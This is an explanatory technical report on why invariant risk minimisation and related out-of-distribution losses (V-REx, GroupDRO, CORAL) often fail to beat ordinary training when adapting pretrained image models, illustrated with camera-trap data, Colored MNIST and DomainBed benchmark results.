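# Why invariant risk minimisation and other out-of-distribution training methods often fail to improve pretrained models

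## Background: pretrained models, new environments and the choice of training loss

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) trains a machine-learning model on data from several sources so that the model relies on patterns that hold in all of them. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues proposed it in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) to help models that do well on familiar data but badly elsewhere. IRM is one of a family of out-of-distribution (OOD) training methods, which change the loss (the number that training minimises) in the hope that the model stays accurate under conditions absent from its training data.

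However, engineers now usually start with a base model, a network already trained on a large general dataset, and train it a little further on labelled examples of their own task (the adaptation data). When researchers use an OOD method instead of ordinary training for this last step, accuracy on new data often stays the same or falls.

### Photographs from new cameras

A camera trap is a fixed camera that takes a picture when heat or motion triggers it. Ecologists train classifiers to identify the animals in the pictures, and want a classifier trained on last year's cameras to work on new ones. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) made this problem one of the ten public tests in *WILDS*. Their wildlife dataset has 203,029 photographs from 323 cameras in several countries, with 182 possible labels, one of which is "empty". They trained on 243 of the cameras and tested on 48 others.

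Each camera here is an *environment* (many papers say *domain*), which is a part of the data that comes from one set of conditions. In a medical dataset, the environments might be hospitals. Koh and colleagues also held back photographs that the 243 training cameras took on other days. Performance on these photographs is *in-distribution* because the conditions match the training data, and performance on photographs from the 48 unseen cameras is *out-of-distribution*.

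Their network was a ResNet-50, a standard image model, pretrained on the labelled photographs of ImageNet. They scored it mainly by macro F1, which combines missed animals and false alarms into one score per species and averages those scores, so that a rare species counts as much as a common one. Macro F1 was 47.0 in-distribution and 31.0 on the unseen cameras, while accuracy fell only from 75.7% to 71.6%. Accuracy depends heavily on common labels, and the share of empty frames varies from camera to camera, so the same model can look quite different under the two measures.

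A drop like this could just mean that the test cameras are harder. The best check is to train a second model on data that includes the test cameras and measure its performance there, but Koh and colleagues did not do this for wildlife. They assigned cameras to the training and test sets at random, so a large difference in difficulty is unlikely, but the exact size of the gap remains uncertain.

In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) had already found a similar gap with 20 cameras in the American Southwest. Their ImageNet-pretrained network misclassified 19.06% of animal photographs at locations it had trained on and 41.04% at new ones, although the overall mix of species was similar. The background is an obvious possible cause. A fixed camera photographs the same rocks and bushes thousands of times, and if impala pass one camera every morning, the bushes at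 that camera predict "impala".

The bushes are then a *spurious feature*, a property of the input that predicts the label in the training environments but whose relation to the label changes elsewhere. The shape of the animal is closer to an *invariant feature*, one whose relation to the label is the same at every camera. Background is probably not the only cause of the gap in error between locations. When Beery and colleagues cropped each photograph to a box around the animal, error fell at both kinds of location, to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the second figure was still more than twice the first. Lighting, camera angle and distance also change between locations, and cropping doesn't remove those differences.

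Classifying photographs from a new camera correctly is an example of *OOD generalisation*. It is easily confused with *OOD detection*, which means noticing that an input is unlike the training data. Bai, Canal and colleagues (2023), in *Feed Two Birds with One Scone*, give the example of a driving system trained in sunshine. It should still recognise a car in snow (generalisation), but it should refuse to classify a deer if it has never had a label for deer (detection). A model can succeed at detection without generalising well. When Bai and colleagues trained an existing detection method on handwritten digits, it separated digits from pictures of clothing almost perfectly, but its accuracy on digits was 97.88% for clean images and only 88.10% for distorted ones. The two aims can even conflict. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) points out that a model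 whose predictions change noticeably in snow is good for detecting the change but poor at classifying what it sees. This report is concerned only with generalisation, which is the aim of IRM and related methods.

### What ordinary training minimises

Ordinary training goes by the name *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM). It pools all the adaptation data and looks for the weights with the lowest average loss:

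$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is a photograph, $y_i$ its label, $f_\theta$ the network with weights $\theta$, and $\ell$ a loss that is large when the network gives the true label a low probability. The formula contains no term for the camera that took the photograph. Training favours any feature that lowers the average loss, whether it is the animal's horns or the bush behind it. This is harmless as long as future data resemble past data. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, notes that the usual justification for ERM rests on that assumption.

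A small example from Arjovsky and colleagues shows how strong the pull of a spurious feature can be. Suppose a quantity $Y$ depends on a cause $X_1$, and a second measurement $X_2$ depends in turn on $Y$:

$$X_1 \sim N(0,\sigma^2), \qquad Y = X_1 + N(0,\sigma^2), \qquad X_2 = Y + N(0,1)$$

There are two training environments, one with $\sigma^2 = 10$ and one with $\sigma^2 = 20$. The task is to predict $Y$ from $X_1$ and $X_2$ with the smallest squared error. Pool the two environments in equal shares, and the ERM solution is

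$$\hat{Y} = \tfrac{1}{16}X_1 + \tfrac{15}{16}X_2.$$

The ERM predictor puts almost all its weight on $X_2$, which is an effect of $Y$ and not a cause, because doing so greatly reduces the training error. Its mean squared error on the training data is about 0.94, compared with 15 for the predictor $\hat{Y} = X_1$. If the instrument that measures $X_2$ is stuck at one million in a new environment, the ERM predictor is wrong by more than 900,000, while $\hat{Y} = X_1$ works as well as before.

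The difference between $X_1$ and $X_2$ is visible only when the environments are kept separate. Regressing $Y$ on $X_1$ alone gives a coefficient of 1 in both. Regressing $Y$ on both variables gives $X_2$ a coefficient of 10/11 (about 0.91) in the first environment and 20/21 (about 0.95) in the second. This change shows that $X_2$ is unstable, but pooling the data hides it. IRM and related losses keep the environments separate during training so that they can use the change. However, the change is small, and dropping $X_2$ would greatly reduce accuracy.

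Arjovsky and colleagues state the goal as a worst case. Write $R^e(f)$ for the expected loss of a model $f$ in environment $e$. The quantity to minimise is then

$$R^{\text{OOD}}(f) = \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}} R^e(f),$$

where $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$ contains every environment that might come up, including those without any training data. Nobody can compute this maximum. Benchmarks substitute a handful of held-out environments, and for a task like the wildlife one they usually report the average over the held-out data, a milder standard than the worst case.

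### Pretraining, and four ways to use a base model

The toy example starts from an untrained predictor, whereas a base model already computes many features before adaptation begins. It may have learned them from labelled photographs, such as those in ImageNet, from unlabelled ones, as the DINO family of image models did, or from pictures paired with captions, as CLIP did. CLIP maps images and texts to vectors so that a picture's vector is close to that of its own caption.

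Pretraining helps a great deal, but pretrained models can still do worse in new environments. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) cite a ResNet-50 for which pretraining raises accuracy from 94% to 98% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. An ImageNet-pretrained network adapted to CIFAR-10 still gets only 82% on STL, a similar set of photographs from a different source.

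We can write the network as $f(x) = v^\top g(x)$, where the feature extractor $g$ turns an image into a list of numbers and the head $v$ turns those numbers into a score for each label. The ways of using a base model differ in which of these parts they change.

**Zero-shot use** changes neither. It needs a model like CLIP that handles text as well as images. Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, used BioCLIP 2, a model of this type for biology. They wrote a short text for each species from its common name, computed the text's vector $w_c$, and picked the species whose vector best matched that of the photograph:

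$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_c\; w_c^\top g(x)$$

**Linear probing** freezes $g$ and trains only the head on the adaptation data. It takes little compute and can neither damage nor improve the pretrained features.

**Full fine-tuning** starts from the pretrained weights and updates both $g$ and $v$. It normally gives the best in-distribution accuracy, but can do worse than linear probing out-of-distribution (OOD). Across ten pairs of datasets, Kumar and colleagues found that full fine-tuning averaged 85% accuracy in-distribution and 59% OOD, compared with 83% and 66% for linear probing. Both methods used an ordinary loss, so the seven-point difference in OOD accuracy came from choosing which weights to update, a choice unrelated to invariance.

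**Low-rank adapters** lie in between. In the version that Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced for language models, each chosen weight matrix $W_0$ stays frozen and training adds a correction to it:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$, with $r$ very small. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix and $r = 4$, this reduces the trainable numbers from a million to 8,000. $B$ starts at zero, so the adapted network begins as an exact copy of the base model. As $r$ grows, the method approaches full fine-tuning. On the language model GPT-3, Hu and colleagues reduced the file saved after adaptation from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. The method limits the rank of the correction but not its size, so an adapter can still change the features substantially.

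### The comparison, and three ways to fail

To find out what the loss contributes when everything else is equal, we can adapt the same base model twice on the same data from several labelled environments, once with the ERM loss and once with an OOD loss. We then measure both adapted models on environments that neither run used.

Holding the base model fixed matters because a better one can improve results by itself. In *Standing on Open Shoulders*, Fergus (2026) adapted two openly released wildlife classifiers, one built on DINOv2 and the other on its successor DINOv3, to British species using the same recipe and no new data. On 20,212 photographs from a separate citizen-science project, the DINOv2 classifier was 88.8% accurate and the DINOv3 classifier 90.6%, though the two did not differ significantly on a smaller, stricter subset. If an OOD method were tested on the newer model and ERM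 on the older one, a gain of this kind could be wrongly attributed to the OOD method.

The tuning has to be fair as well. OOD losses have extra settings, and a researcher who tries more of them, or looks at the test environments, can find one that appears to beat ERM. *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling* (2025) notes that many methods for training on several environments do not consistently beat ERM once model selection is fair. For the wildlife data, Koh and colleagues chose settings using 32 cameras that were in neither the training nor the test set. However, they gave every camera equal weight when training with IRM and a related method, CORAL, but not with ERM.

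In the mildest failures, an OOD loss does no better than ERM. CORAL reached a macro F1 of 32.8 on the unseen cameras, against 31.0 for ERM. Repeated ERM runs had a standard deviation of 1.3, and Koh and colleagues did not count the difference as an improvement. In 2018, Beery and colleagues had also found no gain over their baseline from a method that trains the network to discard information about where a picture was taken.

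An OOD loss can also do worse than ERM. GroupDRO, which concentrates on the environment with the highest loss, scored 23.9 on the same cameras, and IRM scored 15.1, less than half the ERM figure. IRM also scored lower in distribution, at 22.4 compared with ERM's 47.0, so it did not trade in-distribution performance for robustness. Koh and colleagues suspect that the usual code estimates the IRM penalty badly when some environments have few examples. If they are right, the result reflects a failure of the implementation more than of the idea.

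The third failure is that the adapted model does worse than the base model used zero-shot or with only a linear probe, so leaving the features alone would have been better. ERM alone can cause this failure, without an OOD loss. Jeon and colleagues fine-tuned BioCLIP 2 on a camera's past photographs and tested it on later ones from the same camera. Averaged over 20 cameras, accuracy was 75.8% zero-shot and 53.2% after ordinary fine-tuning.

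The shift in that experiment is over time, not between cameras, and it explains only part of the drop in performance. In a second experiment, the training photographs came from all periods, and the fine-tuned model still did worse than the zero-shot model at 214 of 546 cameras. Jeon and colleagues attribute this to scarce and imbalanced data. At a typical camera, the two most common species make up about 71% of the pictures. In the test on later photographs, a low-rank adapter and a loss that corrects for the imbalance, neither of which takes environments into account, together raised the average over the 20 cameras to 82.2%.

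Detecting the third failure therefore requires comparing the OOD loss with linear probing, which freezes the base model and trains only the head, as well as with ERM. In the averages of Kumar and colleagues, linear probing gets 66% on new data and full fine-tuning with ERM gets 59%. An OOD loss that reached 62% would beat ERM by three points but would still be a worse choice than linear probing.

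## What IRM and related methods add to the training loss

ERM pools the data, while IRM and related methods compute something separately for each environment and penalise differences between the results. IRM compares the best classifier for each environment, V-REx and GroupDRO compare the losses, and CORAL and domain-adversarial training compare the features.

Each of these comparisons rests on an assumption about how new environments will relate to the old ones. Every method needs such an assumption, as Arjovsky stressed in the doctoral thesis *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2019), because if test data can be arbitrary, training data carry no information about them.

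### A test case with two features

Arjovsky and colleagues demonstrated IRM on Colored MNIST, a task built from MNIST, a standard collection of greyscale handwritten digits. The task is to tell the digits 0–4 from the digits 5–9. They flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so even a model that recognises every digit is wrong 25% of the time in every environment. They also coloured each digit red or green. The colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other, but only 10% of the time in the test environment.

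| Rule | Error, training environment A | Error, training environment B | Error at test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify by colour | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Classify by shape | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Colour is the spurious feature and shape is the invariant one. If we use error rates in place of the loss, a classifier based on colour has a mean training error of 0.15, while one based on shape has 0.25. ERM therefore selects the colour classifier, which is wrong 90% of the time at test.

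### From invariant causal prediction to IRM

The idea of looking for what stays constant across environments comes from statistics. Invariant causal prediction, published by Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen in 2016, tests subsets of the measured variables and keeps the subsets whose regression errors have the same distribution in every environment. Under suitable assumptions, this identifies causes of the target.

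Arjovsky and colleagues give several reasons why the technique does not carry over to images. It handles only linear models, and the computation it requires grows exponentially with the number of variables. It also requires variables that could plausibly be causes, which individual pixels are not. It also rejects the right answer in the toy example from the previous section, where $Y$ equals $X_1$ plus noise, because the amount of noise differs between the environments.

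IRM lets a network learn the features instead of choosing among given variables, and it asks for a weaker kind of constancy. With $g$ for the feature extractor, $v$ for the head and $R^e$ for the expected loss in environment $e$, the problem is

$$\min_{g,\,v}\ \sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} R^e(v\circ g)\quad\text{subject to}\quad v\in\arg\min_{\bar v} R^e(\bar v\circ g)\ \text{ for every } e\in\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}},$$

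where $\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}$ is the set of training environments. There are two levels of optimisation. The inner one finds the best heads for the features $g$ in each environment, and the constraint requires that one head $v$ be among the best in all of them. The outer level looks for the features and head with the lowest total loss among those that pass.

In the toy example, features that keep only $X_1$ satisfy the IRM constraint because the best coefficient is the same in both environments. Features that keep both variables violate it because the best coefficients differ between environments. Features that keep nothing also satisfy it, since the best prediction is then 0 in both environments, but their high loss rules them out in the outer minimisation.

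For squared error and for cross-entropy (the usual classification loss), the best head outputs the average label given the features. The constraint therefore requires inputs with the same features to have the same average label in every environment. Colour violates this constraint on Colored MNIST, because a given colour goes with the same label 90% of the time in one environment and 80% in the other. Shape satisfies the constraint because it matches the label 75% of the time in both environments.

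### Why IRM needed an approximation

Checking the constraint for one candidate $g$ requires training a separate head to its optimum in every environment, and even a small change to $g$ requires a new check. The wildlife data in the previous section has 243 training cameras, so each step would require 243 inner training runs. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replaced the constraint with a penalty.

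The obvious penalty is the squared distance between $v$ and the best head for environment $e$, but it behaves badly even in the toy example. Take the features $g(x) = (X_1, cX_2)$ and hold the head at $v = (1, 0)$. The prediction is then $X_1$ whatever $c$ is, and $v$ is optimal in both environments only if $c = 0$. In the environment with $\sigma^2 = 10$, the best head is $(1/11,\ 10/(11c))$, and its squared distance from $v$ is

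$$\frac{100}{121}\left(1+\frac{1}{c^2}\right).$$

The penalty is 1.65 at $c = 1$, about 83 at $c = 0.1$ and about 8,265 at $c = 0.01$, but zero at $c = 0$. Gradient descent would therefore move $c$ away from the right value, 0.

The distance explodes because finding the best head involves inverting a matrix. One can skip the inversion and measure instead how badly $v$ violates the equations that define the least-squares solution:

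$$\big\|\,\mathbb{E}[g\,g^\top]\,v-\mathbb{E}[g\,Y]\,\big\|^2$$

In the example this equals $100c^2$, a smooth bowl with its minimum at $c = 0$.

The model can still reduce the penalty without becoming any more invariant. If training halves all the features and doubles the head, the predictions stay the same but the penalty falls to a quarter of its value, and repeating this could bring it close to zero. Arjovsky and colleagues prevented this by fixing the head, which loses nothing in principle because the features can compensate for any invertible change to it. For linear models, they proved that the fixed head can be the single number 1. The whole network $f$ then produces the prediction, and the "classifier" on top just multiplies the output by $w = 1$.

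The last step extends the penalty beyond regression. The expression inside the norm above is, up to a factor of 2, the gradient of the squared error with respect to the head. Putting the gradient of any other loss in its place gives IRMv1, the version that people actually run:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IRMv1}}(f)=\sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}}\left[R^e(f)+\lambda\left(\frac{\partial}{\partial w}R^e(w f)\Big|_{w=1}\right)^{2}\,\right]$$

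The coefficient $\lambda$ controls the strength of the penalty. The dummy scale $w$ is fixed at 1. The derivative of the loss in environment $e$ with respect to $w$ is zero when slightly scaling the network's outputs up or down would not reduce that loss.

For a classifier, stretching the outputs makes it more confident. Suppose a two-label classifier always gives its answer with confidence $p$ and is right a fraction $a_e$ of the time in environment $e$. With the cross-entropy loss, the derivative works out as

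$$\frac{\partial}{\partial w}R^e(wf)\Big|_{w=1}=\log\frac{p}{1-p}\,\big(p-a_e\big).$$

In this simple case, IRMv1 penalises any gap between confidence and accuracy. A classifier that uses shape can set $p = 0.75$ and incur no penalty in either environment. One that uses colour is right 90% of the time in one environment and 80% in the other, so no useful value of $p$ avoids the penalty in both. At $p = 0.85$ the derivatives are −0.087 and +0.087, and their squares sum to 0.015. Colour still has the lower ordinary loss (0.845 summed over the two environments, against 1.125 for shape), but once $\lambda$ exceeds about 20, the penalty outweighs that advantage even at the best value of $p$ for the colour classifier.

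A network that outputs 0 for every image also has a penalty of zero, since rescaling 0 changes nothing. Only the ordinary loss term counts against this useless solution.

One training step of IRMv1 goes as follows:

1. Draw a minibatch (a small random sample) from each environment and run it through the network.
2. Multiply the outputs by $w = 1$ and split each minibatch into two halves.
3. Compute the average loss of each half and its derivative with respect to $w$.
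4. Multiply the two derivatives together, which gives the penalty for that environment.
5. Add $\lambda$ times the penalties to the ordinary losses, and update the network's weights but not $w$.

Splitting the minibatch into halves corrects a bias. The square of a noisy estimate is positive even when the true derivative is zero, whereas the product of two independent estimates equals the squared true derivative on average. The product is still noisy, and for a small minibatch it can be negative.

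IRMv1 needs an environment label for every training example but none at test time. It assumes that the spurious relation varies between the training environments while the invariant one does not. If colour had agreed with the label 90% of the time in both training environments, it would have met the invariance condition as easily as shape. Arjovsky and colleagues proved that, for linear models, invariance across enough sufficiently varied training environments extends to new environments. They did not prove this for neural networks, and others later proved that IRM can fail.

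### Comparing the losses: V-REx and GroupDRO

V-REx dispenses with the classifier on top and compares the losses directly. Krueger and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, proposed penalising their variance:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{V-REx}}(f)=\sum_{e=1}^{m}R^e(f)+\beta\,\operatorname{Var}\big(R^1(f),\dots,R^m(f)\big)$$

On Colored MNIST the error rates for colour are 0.10 and 0.20. Each is 0.05 from their mean, so the variance is 0.0025. The training loss is then $0.30 + 0.0025\beta$ for a model that uses colour and 0.50 for one that uses shape, so shape gives the lower loss once $\beta$ exceeds 80. If the code averages the losses instead of summing them, these values become $0.15 + 0.0025\beta$ and 0.25, and the threshold is 40.

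In one training step, the program computes the average loss of each environment's minibatch, then the mean $\bar R$ and the variance of these averages, and takes the gradient of the total. This is the same as giving the gradient of each environment the weight

$$1+\frac{2\beta}{m}\big(R^e-\bar R\big).$$

For the colour rule with $\beta = 100$, the weights are −4 for the easier environment and +6 for the harder one, so V-REx pushes the loss up where the model does best. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that this is counter-intuitive, but it is how the method makes a model stop using a feature that works better in some environments than in others.

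V-REx also needs environment labels during training, and it assumes that a good model can reach the same loss in every environment. The toy example violates this assumption. The predictor $\hat Y = X_1$ has a mean squared error of 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, so the variance of its errors across environments is 25. The ERM predictor, which relies on $X_2$, has errors of about 0.92 and 0.96, with a variance close to zero. The ERM predictor therefore has the lower V-REx loss for every value of $\beta$, although IRM's constraint rules it out. In their own experiments with linear models, Krueger and colleagues also found that V-REx did poorly and IRM did much better when the noise in the target varied between environments.

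GroupDRO minimises the loss of the worst group (DRO stands for distributionally robust optimisation). In the form used by Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, the objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{g\in\mathcal{G}}\ R^g(f_\theta)\;=\;\min_{\theta}\ \max_{q}\ \sum_{g\in\mathcal{G}}q_g\,R^g(f_\theta),$$

where $g$ now stands for a group and the weights $q_g$ are non-negative and sum to 1. The right-hand form leads to a practical algorithm. Each step first raises the weight of groups with a high loss,

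$$q_g\ \leftarrow\ \frac{q_g\,e^{\eta R^g}}{\sum_{h}q_h\,e^{\eta R^h}},$$

and then updates the network on the loss weighted by $q$. Starting from equal weights with $\eta = 1$, losses of 0.10 and 0.20 change the weights to about 0.475 and 0.525. Repeated over thousands of steps, this concentrates training on whichever group is worst at the time. Sagawa and colleagues found that jumping straight to the worst group at every step, as an earlier algorithm did, could be unstable.

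If the groups are the two training environments of Colored MNIST, GroupDRO selects colour over shape because colour has the lower worst-case error, 20% against 25%. GroupDRO protects against mixtures of the training environments, but the colour error in any such mixture is between 10% and 20%, far below the 90% in the test environment. V-REx is designed for shifts of this kind, which go in the same direction as the difference between the training environments but further. GroupDRO has the same problem in the toy example, where the best coefficient on $X_2$ stays between 0.91 and 0.95 for any weighting of the two environments.

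The result reverses if the groups are finer. Sagawa and colleagues defined one group for each combination of label and spurious attribute. In their Waterbirds dataset, made by pasting photographs of birds onto backgrounds of land or water, the smallest of the four groups, waterbirds on land, has only 56 of the 4,795 training images. If we also group Colored MNIST by label and colour, the colour rule gets every image wrong in the groups where colour and label disagree. Its worst-group error is then 1.00, while the shape rule's is still 0.25, so GroupDRO now selects shape.

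These group labels require more knowledge than environment labels. Somebody has to know that colour is the problem and record it for each training image, whereas IRM and V-REx need only the source of each image. Zhao (2026) notes in *From Approximation to Emergence* that even with group labels, GroupDRO cannot protect a group that is absent from the training data, and that broad groups can hide failures within them.

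### Comparing the features: CORAL and domain-adversarial training

CORAL (correlation alignment) penalises differences between environments in the features themselves. *Deep CORAL* (2016) introduced this penalty for neural networks in domain adaptation, where the engineer has labelled data from one environment and unlabelled data from the one where the model will run. In domain generalisation, the penalty instead compares pairs of training environments.

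In one training step, the program takes a minibatch from each of two environments and collects the features in matrices $Z_1$ and $Z_2$, with one row per image and $d$ columns. It then computes the covariance matrix of each and penalises the difference. *Unsupervised domain adaptation for radioisotope identification in gamma spectroscopy* (2026) gives the minibatch formulas:

$$C_e=\frac{1}{n_e-1}\big(Z_e-\mathbf{1}\bar z_e^{\top}\big)^{\top}\big(Z_e-\mathbf{1}\bar z_e^{\top}\big),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{CORAL}}=\frac{1}{4d^2}\,\|C_1-C_2\|_F^2$$

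Here $n_e$ is the number of images, $\bar z_e$ is the average feature vector, and $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. The network minimises the classification loss plus $\lambda$ times this penalty. The classification loss is essential because, as *Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2016) warns, minimising the penalty alone can produce degenerate features. For example, the penalty is zero if the features are zero for every image. The original penalty compares only covariances, but the version that Koh and colleagues ran on the wildlife photographs also compares means.

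Domain-adversarial training pursues a similar aim with a second classifier, $a$, which tries to tell from the features which environment an image came from. Zhao writes the objective in a form equivalent to

$$\min_{g,\,v}\ \max_{a}\ \ R_{\text{task}}(v\circ g)-\gamma\,R_{\text{env}}(a\circ g),$$

where $R_{\text{env}}$ is the loss of the environment classifier and $\gamma$ a weight. A training step updates $a$ so that it recognises the environments better. It also updates the head $v$ to lower the task loss, and the feature extractor $g$ to lower the task loss while making the job of $a$ harder. If $a$ can do no better than guess, the features carry no information about the environment that $a$ is able to use.

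Both methods need environment labels, and both assume that good features have the same distribution in every environment, whereas IRM's assumption concerns the relation between features and labels. This difference matters on Colored MNIST, where red and green are about equally common in both training environments. If a network keeps only colour, its features have the same mean and variance in each environment, and the environment classifier can do no better than chance. Both methods lead the network to use colour because the penalty is essentially zero and the training error is lower than for shape.

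CORAL does penalise a network that keeps both features. With colour and shape coded as +1 or −1, their covariance is 0.4 in one environment and 0.3 in the other, which gives a small penalty of 0.00125. But the network can avoid this penalty by dropping either feature, and dropping shape lowers training accuracy less than dropping colour does.

A variant that matches the features separately within each label would detect the problem, because among images with the same label, the share of each colour differs between environments. Arjovsky and colleagues agree that this variant could in principle solve Colored MNIST as well as IRM does. It would fail if the mix of digits also changed between environments.

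Matching feature distributions across cameras can reduce accuracy when label frequencies differ. Suppose 50% of the photographs from one camera are empty and 90% from another. A classifier whose features have the same distribution at both cameras must predict "empty" equally often at both. If it is perfect at the first camera, it predicts "empty" for half the photographs at the second, so at least 40% of its answers there are wrong. Its highest possible accuracy at the second camera is therefore 60%, not the 20% that Arjovsky and colleagues give for an example with the same proportions. A classifier trained without the penalty could exceed both figures.

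The usual theoretical argument for matching features across environments relies on an upper bound on the error in a new environment. The bound is the sum of three terms: the error in the old environment, a measure of how easily the features of the two environments can be told apart, and the error of the best single classifier for both. Matching reduces the second term, but Zhao et al. and Arjovsky et al. point out that it can also increase the third by removing information that the classifier needs.

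### Accuracies on Colored MNIST

The measured accuracies are fairly close to the calculated ones. Arjovsky and colleagues averaged ten runs each for ERM, IRM and a network given only greyscale images. Krueger and colleagues added V-REx and GroupDRO using the same settings, and for V-REx they changed only the penalty.

| Method | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4 | 17.1 |
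| GroupDRO (groups = environments) | 88.9 | 22.3 |
| IRM (as IRMv1) | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| V-REx | 71.5 | 68.7 |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5 | 73.0 |
| Best possible using shape alone | 75 | 75 |

The ERM network's training accuracy is above the 85% achievable from colour alone, so it must have memorised some of the randomly flipped labels. Its test accuracy of 17.1% is a little above the 10% that a pure colour classifier would get, so it also makes some use of shape. IRM's accuracy is about 17 points lower than ERM's in training and about 50 points higher at test, but its test accuracy is still 6 points below that of the greyscale network, which receives no colour information.

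The gains depend on how researchers choose the settings. Krueger and colleagues note that some of the accuracies in their comparison came from tuning on the test environment. They also ran V-REx in DomainBed, a benchmark suite that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built to make such comparisons fair, and chose its settings using held-out data from the training environments. On the suite's version of Colored MNIST, ERM scored 52.0%, IRM 51.8% and V-REx 52.1%. Relying on colour raises accuracy on this held-out data just as it does on the training data, so selecting settings by held-out accuracy tends to favour those under which the penalty has the least effect.

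The timing of the penalty also affects the results. Krueger and colleagues got the best results when they increased it sharply after about 100 passes through the data. When they increased it much earlier, before the network had learned any useful features, the penalty drove the network towards a constant output, a useless solution that IRMv1 does not penalise. When they waited too long, the network had memorised the training images and the penalty no longer provided a useful signal. They suggest that in successful training, the network first learns predictive features and then selects the stable ones.

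### What changes with a base model

Arjovsky and colleagues trained small multilayer perceptrons (stacks of fully connected layers) from scratch on Colored MNIST, whereas someone who adapts a base model starts from pretrained weights.

The training loss of a pretrained model is low from an early stage. Zero-shot use or a linear probe can supply a head that already classifies most examples correctly, and even a new random head usually improves quickly on good features. IRMv1, V-REx and GroupDRO all derive their training signal from the losses in the training environments, so there is less time between the features becoming useful and the signal fading. Model size makes this worse. A ResNet-50 has about 25 million parameters, enough to fit a modest set of adaptation data exactly, and the penalties are near zero once every training loss is near zero.

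The minibatches also contain fewer examples from each environment. Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2023) report in *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?* that the original code used all 50,000 training images in every step, which is rarely practical with a large network. Smaller batches are not harmful in themselves, since reducing the batch to 1,000 images raised IRMv1's accuracy on Colored MNIST from 67.13% to 68.33%. But with two environments, a batch of 1,000 still has about 500 images from each. With 243 cameras, it would have about four from each, far too few to estimate a camera's loss or the IRMv1 penalty reliably. CORAL has a similar difficulty because the final features of a ResNet-50 have 2,048 dimensions, so each covariance matrix has more than four million entries to estimate from a handful of photographs.

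Most importantly, the base model already computes useful features. In the two-stage account of Krueger and colleagues, pretraining has largely completed the first stage, and the remaining step is to select among these features, which may take only a small change to the head. With full fine-tuning, however, the gradient of the penalty reaches every weight, including those that compute the useful features. None of the five losses includes a term for preserving what the model learned in pretraining. This did not matter on Colored MNIST, because the network had no pretrained features to lose.

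## Results with ImageNet-pretrained networks, and how the choice of checkpoint changes them

By 2020, researchers had published results for more than thirty domain-generalisation methods, but on different networks, data splits and tuning procedures. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) reran eight of them alongside ERM under identical conditions. None beat ERM's average accuracy by more than about one percentage point. Because of this study, later papers have had to show a gain over a well-tuned ERM baseline.

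### DomainBed: the same network and the same tuning budget

Their test suite, DomainBed, has seven datasets. Two are variants of MNIST, on which they trained a small network from scratch. On the other five they fine-tuned a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet:

- **PACS**: photographs, art, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of object.
- **VLCS**: four collections of photographs.
- **Office-Home**: 65 kinds of object, shown as art, clip art, product pictures and ordinary photographs.
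- **Terra Incognita**: animals at four of the camera locations of Beery and colleagues.
- **DomainNet**: 586,575 images in six styles, with 345 labels.

"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" held out each environment in turn and trained networks on the rest. For each held-out environment, it tried 20 random hyperparameter settings for every method, including ERM. It ran the whole study three times with new random choices, training 45,900 networks in total.

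The table gives accuracy (%) on the hidden environments, with settings chosen on held-out data from the training environments.

| Method | VLCS | PACS | Office-Home | Terra Incognita | DomainNet | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 77.4 | 85.7 | 67.5 | 47.2 | 41.2 | 63.8 |
| IRM | 78.1 | 84.4 | 66.6 | 47.9 | 35.7 | 62.5 |
| GroupDRO | 77.2 | 84.1 | 66.9 | 47.0 | 33.7 | 61.8 |
| CORAL | 77.7 | 86.0 | 68.6 | 46.4 | 41.8 | 64.1 |

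IRM trails ERM by 1.3 points on average, and nearly all of that gap comes from DomainNet, the largest of the five datasets. On the other four, the mean difference is 0.2 points, and IRM is slightly ahead on two of them. IRM's results on DomainNet also varied much more, with a standard error of 1.9 points against 0.2 for ERM.

ERM did better than any earlier published result. On Office-Home, for example, it averaged 67.5%, compared with a previous best of 65.5%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that this was due to the larger network, strong data augmentation (random crops, flips and colour changes) and careful tuning. A later baseline, ERM++, takes the same approach further. Some methods that had earlier been reported to beat ERM were probably compared with a weak version of it. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude only that ERM proved hard to beat on these datasets, not that no method can beat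 it.

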